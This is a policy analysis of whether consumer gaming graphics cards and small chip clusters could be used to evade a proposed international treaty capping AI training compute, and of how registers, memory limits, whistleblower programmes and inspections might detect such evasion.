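Rahman's simulation models only data-centre chips, so it does not show how far consumer devices could go. The hardware options in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* come from NVIDIA, Google and Huawei, and none is a gaming card. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues called for a precise estimate of how much computing power people could pool from consumer graphics cards, and nobody seems to have published one since. Sales figures and manufacturers' specifications are enough for a rough estimate.

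### The computing power in people's homes

Advertised speeds make gaming cards look better for AI training than they are. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists its top gaming card at 3,352 trillion AI operations a second, while NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion. But the gaming card's figure is for very coarse 4-bit numbers, and both figures assume the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. Ordinary training can't skip them, and it mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*, a third-party listing, gives the card's speed without skipping as 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about a fifth of an H100's.

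| | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second | 209.5 trillion | 990 trillion |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Speed of reading memory | 1.79 terabytes a second | 3.35 terabytes a second |
| Maximum power | 575 watts | 700 watts |
| Approximate price in 2025 | $2,500 | $25,000 |

Most gamers own a much slower card than the RTX 5090. Kundu reports in *Nvidia dominates discrete GPU market with 92% share* that the most common card among users of the game store Steam in November 2025 was the RTX 3060, with a 4.33% share. That card has about an eighth of the RTX 5090's speed, so it would take nearly forty of them to match one H100. MIRI's estimate that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware therefore fits expensive gaming computers better than ordinary ones.

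Manufacturers shipped about 115 million of these cards for desktop computers from the start of 2024 through September 2026. *Nvidia dominates gaming GPU market with 95 percent share* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives 34.7 million for 2024, and *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) gives 44.8 million for 2025. Another 35.5 million shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Laptops add several million more each quarter. Growth has stalled for now because AI companies' demand for memory has pushed up the price of gaming cards, and Peddie expects shipments to fall to 33.6 million in 2028.

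If the average card has between a fortieth and a tenth of an H100's speed, those 115 million cards add up to roughly 3 to 12 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so home computers would have had roughly a fifth to three-quarters as much computing power as the world's AI chips. That fraction is probably shrinking, because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

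A violator would need very little of this to reach the Strict Threshold. The number of cards that could perform 10^24 operations in a year is:

cards = 10^24 / (speed × utilisation × seconds in a year)

For the RTX 5090 at 30% utilisation, this gives 10^24 / (2.095 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 3.16 × 10^7), or about 500 cards. The table repeats the calculation for the RTX 3060 and at two other utilisation levels. The lowest level is the average for a card that trains at 30% of its rated speed for eight hours a day.

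| Utilisation over the year | RTX 5090s needed | RTX 3060s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 2,500 |
| 30% | 500 | 4,100 |
| 10% | 1,500 | 12,400 |

Even the largest number is only one in every 3,600 desktop cards sold in 2025. If only raw speed mattered, a few hundred enthusiasts or a small town's worth of ordinary gamers could break the ban in a year. Nearly all the difficulty is getting the cards to train one useful model together.

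### What fits on one card

In a plain DiLoCo run, every home would need a full copy of the model. Training takes at least 14 bytes of memory per parameter, so a card with 24 GB can train a model of at most about 1.7 billion parameters, and the RTX 5090, with 32 GB, at most about 2.3 billion. The real limits are lower because the card also needs some memory for the text it is processing.

A network could still spend 10^24 FLOP on such a small model by giving it an enormous amount of text:

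10^24 / (6 × 1.7 billion) ≈ 98 trillion tokens

The efficient amount of training data for a model of that size is about 34 billion tokens, and the network would train it on almost 3,000 times as much. That would mean going through a dataset the size of DeepSeek-V3's between six and seven times.

Scaling-law estimates suggest that at least 94% of that computing would be wasted, even before counting the losses from averaging hundreds of replicas. With the original constants of the Chinchilla scaling law, the finished model would be about as good as one trained efficiently with 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. With constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated in 2024, the figure is only 1.2 × 10^22, barely above the level at which monitoring begins. Both estimates are rough because neither set of constants was fitted to anything near 3,000-fold overtraining.

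Storing the numbers more compactly would help only a little. If training took half as much memory per parameter, the same card could train a 3.4-billion-parameter model, but the model would still be overtrained about 700-fold.

Such a run would violate the MIRI draft but would pose little threat. A model with 1.7 billion parameters runs on a recent phone, and companies already give away better models than this network could produce.

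### Splitting one model among many homes

To make good use of 10^24 FLOP, a developer would train a model of about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. Training it takes nearly 1,280 GB of memory, which requires at least 54 cards with 24 GB each, or 40 RTX 5090s. No home has that many, so the network would have to split each replica among dozens of homes by pipeline parallelism, with each home holding a few of the model's layers.

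The homes would then have to pass data to each other constantly. Forty RTX 5090s running at 30% of their rated speed could process about 4,600 tokens a second. If the model were as wide as Covenant-72B, each token would add 16 kilobytes to what a home sends forward, and a gradient of the same size would later travel back:

4,600 tokens × 16,384 bytes × 2 directions × 8 bits ≈ 1.2 Gbit/s

The average household can upload at 57 Mbit/s in the United States and 47 Mbit/s in China, according to Ookla speed-test figures that Rahman cites. Both speeds are less than a twentieth of what training across homes would need without compression. Pluralis Research's hundredfold compression would cut the requirement to about 12 Mbit/s, which most home connections could manage. Training across homes is therefore plausible only if compression that strong works in a very long pipeline.

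Rahman's simulation never splits a model across forty sites, so the efficiency of such a pipeline is unknown. In the simulation's pessimistic case, a pipeline of eight stages keeps 56% of its useful computing. If losses kept multiplying at the same rate, a pipeline of forty stages would keep 0.56^5, or less than 6%. But the losses may not multiply like this, and Rahman's best guess is much more favourable.

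Home computers also become unavailable when people shut them down, restart them or play games on them. If each of forty computers were available 95% of the time, all forty would be available at once only 13% of the time, and a simple pipeline stops when any one is missing. Even when nothing fails, a batch of text has to cross 39 home connections and come back, which adds about four seconds at 50 milliseconds per crossing. To avoid leaving cards idle, the network must keep many batches in progress at once, and each batch takes up memory.

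In 2023 Ryabinin and colleagues introduced SWARM, a training method designed for unreliable machines. It assigns several machines to each stage of the pipeline, sends work around any that fail, and moves machines between stages when a stage falls behind. Their main demonstration used cheap data-centre chips rented from cloud companies, which can withdraw them at short notice. This imitated the unreliability of home computers, but the demonstration did not include any home computers.

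SWARM also relies on larger models spending more time computing for each unit of data they send. This helps networks of large machines more than networks of small ones, because a home graphics card can hold only a small part of a large model. As the model gets wider, fewer layers fit on each card and the data has to pass through more homes.

The closest published tests of training on home hardware are Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter run and its 7.5-billion-parameter run with volunteers. They show that a pipeline over the internet can train a model several times larger than one gaming card could handle. Both runs are still far below the Strict Threshold. Efficient training of a 7.5-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold, and the 91-billion-parameter model would be twelve times as large.

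Another approach is to divide a mixture-of-experts model by its experts, the separate parts that handle different tokens. Ryabinin and Gusev proposed this for volunteers' computers in 2020, and Zhang and colleagues developed a related method, SPES, in 2025. Each home would store only a few experts, so the model could have far more parameters than one graphics card can hold. No published run has used this approach at a size relevant to the treaties.

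The larger recent decentralised training runs, such as INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, used data-centre chips. CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison trained models using idle time on chips at 13 sites, but those chips belonged to computing providers. Organisers who can choose their hardware evidently prefer a few strong machines, as the experiments on averaging would suggest.

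### How many people would join

Volunteer computing has attracted far more people than a violator would need. At its peak, Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million ordinary processors, and Kryś and colleagues calculate that the graphics cards did about 94% of the work. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in a year would take between 0.1% and 4.4% of that number of graphics cards. A network of 280,000 people, each with an RTX 3060, would reach that total in about 16 days at an average utilisation of 10%.

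Folding@home is a useful comparison for the number of participants but a misleading one for how the computers work together. It gives each computer its own piece of a simulation, which the computer finishes alone and sends back hours or days later. A slow or missing computer delays only its own piece, whereas a slow computer in a pipeline holds up dozens of others. Kryś and colleagues warn against translating the project's raw speed into AI training.

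Folding@home peaked in early 2020, when it was studying the coronavirus and many people were at home looking for a way to help. It could advertise, and universities and technology companies encouraged people to take part. An AI project that broke a treaty would have to recruit people for something illegal and widely thought dangerous. Some would join anyway, perhaps because they opposed the treaty or expected a share of the profits, but it is hard to believe that hundreds of thousands would.

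Owners would also pay for the electricity. An RTX 5090 running at full power all year uses about 5,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly half as much as a typical American household. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $750 a year. Owners also couldn't use the card for games during that time.

Participation in open AI projects has so far been modest. Covenant-72B had at least 70 contributors over three months, and INTELLECT-2 had more than 800 machines. That many machines could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year if each had an RTX 5090 running constantly at 30% utilisation, but they would fall far short if they were ordinary gaming computers. The network behind Covenant-72B performed about 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second, as many as 14,000 RTX 5090s would at 30% utilisation.

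These figures make a secret network of a few hundred committed people with expensive cards more plausible than a mass movement of gamers. Data-centre chips would suit such a network better, since sixteen H100s match the speed of 76 RTX 5090s and can hold a large model without splitting it between homes. Its members would use gaming cards mainly if governments had made data-centre chips too hard to get.

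### Gaming cards in bulk

American export controls restrict sales of advanced data-centre chips to China but largely exempt consumer cards. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), simulated how many gaming cards Chinese organisations could stockpile by 2035 and what they could train with them. It estimated that a well-funded effort could build a supercomputer from hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards, and that stricter rules and enforcement would cut the number by about two-thirds.

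IAPS found that top gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offered three to six times the theoretical speed per dollar. It also estimated that a data-centre chip would train large models about three times faster than a gaming card in 2025, and about five times faster by 2035. Gaming cards have lower rated speeds and read their memory more slowly, and NVIDIA has limited the AI performance of some of them so that companies will buy its more expensive chips.

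Gaming cards' price advantage may have narrowed since then. At $2,500 for an RTX 5090 and $25,000 for an H100, the gaming card offers only about twice as much 16-bit speed per dollar, and gaming cards have become more expensive in 2026. The H100 is also nearly five times as fast on paper, so putting it at only three times as fast in actual training may overstate the gaming card's performance. A buyer would also need extra servers, cabling and electricity for the larger number of cards.

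IAPS ran simulations before GPT-5 existed and forecast that the stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly, and within five years to train a model with as much compute as it expected GPT-5 to use. The first forecast is easy to believe, because a hundred thousand RTX 5090s at 20% utilisation would perform GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in about two months. IAPS thought that driver software, the shape of the cards and limited warranty support would cause problems, but that a substantial engineering effort could probably overcome them. Chinese workshops were already rebuilding gaming cards to fit in data centres, sometimes adding memory.

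All of this assumes that the cards are together in data centres with fast connections. Inspectors could look for such data centres as they would for any other covered cluster. The study shows that gaming cards can do serious AI training under these conditions, but not that they can do it from people's homes.

A smaller collection is harder to classify. Seventy-five RTX 5090s in one room fall just short of sixteen H100-equivalents and have 2,400 GB of memory, nearly twice as much as sixteen H100s. Rahman's recommended memory limit would not cover them, because it counts only high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards don't have. For the purposes of a treaty, this is a small unregistered cluster of consumer products. Its owner has no privacy interest comparable to a family's, and the machines can exchange data over fast local cables. But a shop selling the cards would have no duty to report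 the sales, so governments would find the cluster harder to trace than one made of H100s.

### Changing a model at home

Home computers are much more useful for altering a finished model than for training one from scratch. Fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of selected text) can leave the original parameters fixed and train a small set of added ones. The graphics card then has to hold only the original model, which it can store at 4 bits per parameter. At that size, a model with 32 billion parameters takes 16 GB and fits on a good gaming card. Training all of its parameters would need about 450 GB.

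The computing is also manageable. Fine-tuning that model on 100 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or three and a half days on one RTX 5090 at 30% utilisation. The MIRI draft's limit on post-training is 10^23 FLOP, which is 5,000 times higher and would take one such card fifty years to reach. The limit therefore does not restrict what an individual is likely to do at home, such as removing a model's safety training.

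Fifty RTX 5090s could reach the limit in a year. Reinforcement learning is the most promising way to combine them, because most of the machines only run the model to generate attempts at problems. In INTELLECT-2, according to Epoch AI, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training. The speed of text generation depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it does arithmetic. An RTX 5090 reads memory more than half as fast as an H100, so gaming cards are better suited to this work than their 16-bit arithmetic speed implies. A violator would still want a few data-centre chips to update the model, so the most likely network would include both small clusters and home computers.

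It is less certain how much such training would gain, given that INTELLECT-2 seems to have ended up worse than its starting model.

### Running recent models at home

People can also run a capable model at home without training one. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on one top gaming card matched the best models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. On LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the top home model of July 2025 had only just passed the best model of the previous October.

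Epoch AI adds that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The data also end in August 2025. More recent comparisons cover open models of any size, many of them far too large for a gaming card. These models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October.

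The only evidence for single cards is a forecast by Osman (2026). In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk at an engineering conference, he predicted that one RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a large open Chinese model, in roughly 18 months. If GLM 5.2 was about four months behind the frontier, the total lag would be nearly two years. This is one practitioner's prediction about one model, but it suggests the earlier range of 6 to 12 months may now be too short.

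Small models improve quickly because large companies train them with far more computing power than home users could assemble, and a pause would restrict that training. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B, one of the home models in Epoch AI's comparison, on about 36 trillion tokens. That took roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would be illegal under the MIRI draft. The largest legal run could train a model of that size on only about 5 trillion tokens. Owners of gaming computers would keep the models they had already downloaded but would get no new ones trained on this scale. Further gains would have to come from fine-tuning or from algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance.

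## Whether a distributed training network would be found

Anyone who runs a training network has to buy chips, power them and find people to maintain them. Inspectors can look for signs of these activities, but most of their methods are designed for large data centres and work much less well on sites with sixteen chips.

### Satellite images and electricity use

A large data centre is easy to recognise from above, mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this becomes harder as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers resemble those of a hospital or hotel. At 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container and uses the kind of air-conditioning that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

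In a 2025 experiment, a computer program searched public satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may well do better, but more detailed pictures won't help if there is nothing unusual to see.

Electricity records have the same weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Sixteen chips would use about 21 kilowatts, roughly as much as eighteen American homes. Millions of ordinary businesses use more. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman's simulation study, also rates internet traffic monitoring as very weak.

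### Purchase records

Records of who bought the chips are more useful, because a chip's sale leaves the same records wherever the chip ends up. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced about 78% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only 15%. Governments could learn more than this. Under the MIRI draft, they would collect several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server companies, and compare them with owners' declarations.

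Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that such tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and Rahman's $31 million network needs only 544. Some of the missing chips are probably on the black market, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They recommend sting operations, in which police pose as buyers or sellers, and rate these very useful for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips within a country.

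*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests checking the suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment, but says that spreading training over many small clusters makes all such searches harder.

Investigators can also track spending. Rahman argues that they could easily detect a private company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on AI hardware. Auditors could look for split chip orders much as banks look for split deposits. This argument is convincing for the $441 million network in his simulation, but much less so for the $1.6 million network that would break the MIRI draft's ban, because many universities and start-ups legitimately spend that much on chips.

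Purchase records would reveal even less about gaming cards. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer hardware out of their analysis, and nobody appears to have published a test of what retail records would show. A distributor might notice an order for several hundred high-end cards, but a single card is an ordinary purchase that no shop would have to report. If people joined a network with cards they already owned, there would be no new purchase to notice.

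### The people who maintain the sites

Chips break down, so somebody has to maintain every site. Meta had about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours while training Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, a site with sixteen chips would have a failure every 130 days, and a network of 101 such sites would have one every 31 hours. Technicians could fix some of these remotely, but others would need a visit.

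Every technician could report the network. Rahman considers this one of the best defences against distributed training, because a larger network needs more people. A simple calculation shows how much the number of sites matters. Suppose a network employs two people per site, and each independently has the same chance, p, of reporting it at some point during the run. The chance that at least one of them does is:

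1 − (1 − p)^(number of people)

The table applies this to four of Rahman's networks.

| Sites | Hardware cost | At least one report if p = 1% | At least one report if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.6 million | 4% | 0.4% |
| 34 | $31 million | 50% | 7% |
| 101 | $91 million | 87% | 18% |
| 625 | $441 million | Nearly 100% | 71% |

Nobody knows what p would be. A technician might not realise what the chips were for, and one crew could look after several sites. But governments would probably sign such a treaty only if many people were frightened of superintelligence, and some of those people might work for the network.

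In April 2026, MIRI was very confident that whistleblowers would expose a secret training network. It argued that such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, and that nobody could guarantee the silence of all the technicians. In Rahman's paper, which appeared a month later, the largest network has 4,706 sites and the smallest that breaks the ban has two. MIRI's argument is good for very large networks, but a violator could break the treaty with a small network run by a few trusted colleagues.

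The MIRI draft is meant to make reporting safer. Governments would have to provide confidential channels, with the option of anonymity, and protect informants and their families from retaliation. Confidentiality agreements could not stop anyone from reporting a violation, and informants who had to flee would be entitled to asylum. Scher and colleagues mention cash rewards only as an option, because a government might object to others paying its citizens to inform on it.

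Rahman is more in favour of paying informants. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate had passed by the time of his paper, would offer such rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. Rahman wants a similar programme for illegal training runs. If the owners of the $31 million network were fined the cost of their hardware, an informant would receive between $3 million and $9 million. That would tempt many technicians, but only if the authorities could collect the fine.

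### Twenty inspections a year

Once there is a tip or a suspicious invoice, inspectors have to visit the site. Under the MIRI draft, any member country with credible information about dangerous AI activities may request a challenge inspection, which the United States and China must both approve. The country to be inspected then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both that country and the one that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors.

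The draft allows at most 20 of these inspections a year in any one country, unless the United States and China agree to change the limit. Rahman's violator needs two years to finish training. If a network were all in one country, inspectors making 20 visits a year would need 20 months to visit every site for 34 sites, five years for 101, and 235 years for 4,706.

Inspectors might not have to visit every site, because MIRI expects that evidence from one could lead them to the others. Rahman adds that they should coordinate their inspections of the suspected sites, because modern training software can keep running when a few sites disappear. Twenty simultaneous visits would shut down more than half of a 34-site network, but only about a fifth of a 101-site network. The limit on visits applies to each country separately, so inspectors could make more visits if the sites were spread across several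 countries.

Investigators would also have to prove what the chips were doing. Sixteen H100s in an office are legal under the exemption, and their owner could deny any connection to a network. MIRI's post mentions random inspections, but the treaty text requires credible information before an inspection.

These limits apply only to challenge inspections under the treaty. A country's own police could search as many sites as its courts allowed, so the cap matters little when a private group breaks the law in a country that wants to catch it, and much more when the government itself is cheating. Both the United States and China must agree to every inspection, so either could block one on its own soil.

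The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters based this procedure, is stricter. A challenge inspection under that convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. Even so, no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Rahman cites nuclear inspections between the United States and Russia as a precedent. The New START treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but only at sites the other had declared, so it is weak evidence that rivals would open places they wanted to hide.

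### Private groups and governments

Rahman rates six countermeasures separately against private groups and governments. The ratings are his judgements and do not come from the simulation.

| Method | Against private groups | Against governments |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Limit on unregistered memory | Medium | Medium |
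| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low |
| Internet-traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low |

Rahman recommends the first four. He rejects limits on internet speed because they would impose an extreme burden on everyone else.

A private group has to hide from its own government, which can demand bank records, question employees and search buildings. If the government is the violator, it controls the police and the records, and it can pay for chips from a secret budget. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* distinguishes methods that need little or no access to the suspected country from those that need its approval. Satellites are of the first kind, but they can't pick out small sites. Inspections could confirm what is there, but they need the country's approval. Rahman's "medium" rating for challenge inspections against governments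 therefore looks generous, at least for the United States and China.

Rahman and the MIRI drafters (Scher and colleagues) disagree about how useful whistleblowers are. Rahman rates them low against governments because one country's programme cannot easily reach insiders in another. The drafters rate them as very useful for checking on other countries, even for clusters of sixteen chips. They argue that even a carefully divided state project involves many people, and that foreign inspectors have few other ways to learn about it.

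The history of nuclear weapons partly supports both views. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear site, gave details of its secret weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, about two decades after Israel is thought to have built its first weapon. He then spent 18 years in prison. State secrets get out, but an AI treaty would need somebody to come forward within a year or two.

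A government might not need a network of small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not fully rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. With 10,000, a government could reach the Strict Threshold in little more than a day. Distributed training is therefore mainly a concern with private groups, which are easier to catch. Secret government data centres would threaten the treaty even if it had no exemption for small clusters.

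### Networks that recruit in public

Finding an openly recruited volunteer network takes no special intelligence work. An investigator with suitable hardware could have joined the Covenant-72B run. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the best-known start-ups in decentralised training had raised around $145 million by mid-2025.

Stopping such a network may be much harder. Kryś and colleagues explain that most networks still have central control, such as a server that combines the updates or an organisation that assigns work to the machines. A court can order the server's owner or the organisation to stop. In a fully peer-to-peer network, the machines would coordinate directly and check each other's work, and new ones could replace any that dropped out. Nobody had built a fully decentralised training system by mid-2025, but Prime Intellect had made building one a goal. Kryś and colleagues report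 that people in the field recognise this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

Something similar happened with music sharing. Napster, which ran a central index of songs, shut down its service in 2001 after American courts ruled against it. Later file-sharing networks had no central index and survived years of lawsuits.

A training run is more fragile than a file-sharing network because it needs many participants to stay for months. With a tenth of its computing power, Covenant-72B would have needed more than five years to reach the Strict Threshold, instead of about 190 days. Its contributors used expensive servers that police could seize, and the threat of losing one would probably persuade many owners to leave. If a banned project could recruit hundreds of thousands of gamers, threatening them would be harder.

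Governments would have to act early and in many countries at once, including some outside the treaty. In a plain DiLoCo run, any site left open would still have a partly trained model that it could keep training or give away. Kryś and colleagues note that running a model for many users still takes specialised chips, usually in central clusters, where governments can intervene. But developers are working on decentralised ways to run models too.

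## What monitoring smaller hardware would require

The least intrusive way for governments to extend monitoring to smaller hardware would be to add a second limit to the definition of a covered chip cluster. The most intrusive would be to put controls inside every chip, including those in home computers.

### A limit on memory

In April 2026 MIRI widened the definition of a covered cluster to include any set of chips that exceeds sixteen H100s in either speed or "accelerator memory" (1,280 GB). The change targets chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. NVIDIA's A100, an older data-centre chip, has the same 80 GB as an H100 but about a third of the speed. Fifty A100s stay just under the speed limit and have 4,000 GB between them. With only a speed limit, one exempt site could therefore train a much larger model than sixteen H100s could.

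The table shows how many chips of each type a site could have without registering.

| Chip | Speed limit only | With the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 16 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (128 GB) | 26 | 10 |
| NVIDIA GH200 (144 GB) | 16 | 8 |
| NVIDIA H100 (80 GB) | 16 | 16 |

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman estimates that the clause would cut the largest model an exempt site can train from 240 billion to about 91 billion parameters. A violator would need about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model. For the $31 million network in his simulation, that would mean 170 sites instead of 34. If two people worked at each site and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would rise from 50% to 97%.

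MIRI's April announcement said the clause nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, while Rahman's paper a month later put the increase at about 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The later figure is probably the better guide because it applies to a specific size of training run. A 50% increase is consistent with using five times as many sites only if each site costs about a third as much as before, which is roughly right for sites with sixteen A100s.

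The clause doesn't cover sites with sixteen H100s, which have exactly 1,280 GB and so don't exceed the limit. Rahman's cheapest network for breaking the MIRI draft's ban uses two such sites and would still cost $1.6 million under the clause. At 100 Mbit/s, his two most expensive networks also use sixteen-H100 sites. Even at 10^25 FLOP, the clause matters only on slow connections, because at 300 Mbit/s the cheapest network in his paper already uses these sites and costs $18.6 million. MIRI's claim that the clause "closes the distributed training loophole" is therefore too strong. Rahman claims only that the clause makes evasion more expensive and complicated.

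The newly covered owners would mostly be companies and universities with older or unusually memory-rich chips. They would have to register and perhaps move their chips to a declared facility. Rahman rates this burden as low, since a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory. But some newer servers have far more. A server with eight AMD MI300X chips has 1,536 GB, so a laboratory with one would have to register it, even though it has only two-thirds of the speed that triggers registration.

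### Gaming cards under the two limits

It is unclear whether the memory limit applies to gaming cards. "Accelerator memory" would normally include the GDDR memory on a graphics card, but MIRI's explanation of the change mentions only high-bandwidth memory. Rahman likewise lists rendering farms with GDDR cards among the equipment that would escape registration. (He also writes at one point that registration starts at 4,000 GB, which looks like a slip, because the rest of his paper uses 1,280.)

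The speed limit has an ambiguity of its own. Scher and colleagues rate chips with a formula that American export rules also use:

rating = operations a second (in trillions) × bits per number

An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its 16-bit rating is 990 × 16 = 15,840. The limit for a cluster is sixteen times that, or 253,440. An RTX 5090's 16-bit rating is 209.5 × 16 = 3,352, but it runs eight times as fast with 4-bit numbers, which doubles its rating to 1,676 × 4 = 6,704. The MIRI draft doesn't specify which format to use. The choice between 16-bit and 8-bit makes no difference for an H100, which may be why nobody noticed the omission.

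| Card | Cards needed to exceed the speed limit (16-bit) | Speed limit (highest rating) | Memory limit, if GDDR counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 76 | 38 | 41 |
| RTX 5080 (16 GB) | 141 | 71 | 81 |
| RTX 3060 (12 GB) | About 620 | About 310 | 107 |

The memory clause would affect gaming cards only if inspectors counted GDDR. If they did, and went by 16-bit speed, the clause would nearly halve the number of top gaming cards that someone could keep in one place. If they instead used each card's highest speed rating, an owner of RTX 5090s would reach the speed limit before the memory limit, so the clause would make no difference to them, though it would still affect owners of slower cards.

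No household comes close to any of these numbers, but some harmless owners do. An internet café with 107 RTX 3060s would have to register if GDDR memory counted, even though it has less computing speed than three H100s. In 2025 Apple sold a Mac Studio desktop with up to 512 GB of memory that its graphics processor can use. On a literal reading, three with that much memory in one office would be a covered cluster.

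Leaving GDDR out has a drawback too, because it exempts a room of 75 RTX 5090s. The clause could instead count memory only on chips above a certain speed, which would cover that room but not the café. Either version would miss gaming cards spread among homes, since each home would be far below both limits.

### Registering every powerful chip

A register of individual chips would cover owners whatever the size of their cluster. Scher and colleagues considered requiring a register of every chip and sale above one H100-equivalent, but settled for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales.

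Article VI of the MIRI draft seems to go much further. It forbids anyone to sell or transfer AI chips unless the coalition's technical body authorises and tracks the transaction, although the body would normally approve sales between member countries. Governments must also monitor every new AI chip until its owner installs it in a declared cluster, which would leave no new chips for exempt clusters. Because the draft's definition of AI chips includes graphics processors, the article, read literally, would even stop shops from selling gaming cards for home use. This is evidently unintended, and a future annex would have to specify which chips the article covers.

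A proper register would need a serial number for each chip, a named owner, and a report whenever ownership changed. It would also need rules for broken chips, since an owner could report a working chip as scrap. The MIRI draft already has such rules for declared clusters. A broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction, and nobody may resell its parts without permission. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price to get them out of circulation.

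The threshold of one H100-equivalent would miss the A100, which Rahman often finds to be the best chip for a violator. A register aimed at distributed training would therefore have to start lower, perhaps at a quarter of an H100, or add up each buyer's purchases.

The cost of a chip register would be modest. There are about 20 million leading AI chips in the world, while American states register more than 280 million vehicles. If each entry cost $20 a year to maintain, the register would cost about $400 million a year, and the annual fee per chip would be less than 0.1% of an H100's price. Privacy is a minor concern for the companies and universities that own most of these chips.

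Rahman considers a register especially useful against distributed training, which wastes computing power and so needs more chips than training in a data centre. He still expects gaps, because distributed training can use mixed hardware and a violator could combine registered chips with older, unregistered ones. A register also records only who owns a chip, so a university with sixteen registered H100s could contribute them to a banned training run without any change to its entry.

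### Registering gaming cards

Including gaming cards would make monitoring a much larger task. Manufacturers shipped 44.8 million of them for desktop computers in 2025, more than twice the world's stock of leading AI chips. Every buyer would have to give their name, including anyone who bought a used card from a friend. Governments would also have to persuade existing owners to report their cards.

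Canada tried something similar in 1995, when Parliament passed a law requiring owners to register rifles and shotguns. The government expected a net cost of about C$2 million, but in 2002 the country's auditor general warned that the firearms programme would cost more than C$1 billion by 2005. Parliament abolished the register for these guns in 2012. The programme also licensed gun owners, so its cost wasn't for the register alone. Spread over about seven million guns, it came to roughly C$140 each. At that rate, registering the 115 million desktop cards shipped since the start of 2024 would cost about C$16 billion. An online system would surely be cheaper, though many owners would see less reason to register a graphics card than a gun.

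A cheaper version could cover only the fastest cards. The United States has experience drawing that line in its export rules. According to an IAPS study of those rules, exporters needed a licence to send high-end gaming cards to China, but the cards qualified for a special exception because they were not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". IAPS advised the government to keep this distinction for the time being because it knew of no purely technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around.

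From October 2023, US export rules restricted sales to China of even gaming cards if their performance rating reached 4,800, about 30% of an H100's. NVIDIA then released a Chinese version of its top gaming card, the RTX 4090 D, with a rating of about 4,700, and later the RTX 5090 D, with a rating of 4,750. A treaty that registered cards above a fixed speed would probably give manufacturers the same incentive to stay just under the limit, and buyers could make up the difference with a few more cards.

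The export test based on marketing is simple and would protect gamers, but it depends on the manufacturer's intent rather than the buyer's use. A treaty that used it to decide which individual cards must be registered would also need a separate limit for clusters. Otherwise, a warehouse of gaming cards would be exempt.

Even a complete register of hardware would reveal little about people training a model together from their homes. If 500 people each used one registered RTX 5090, inspectors checking the register would see 500 ordinary customers. To detect the training, they would need to know what the cards were doing, or at least which of them were communicating.

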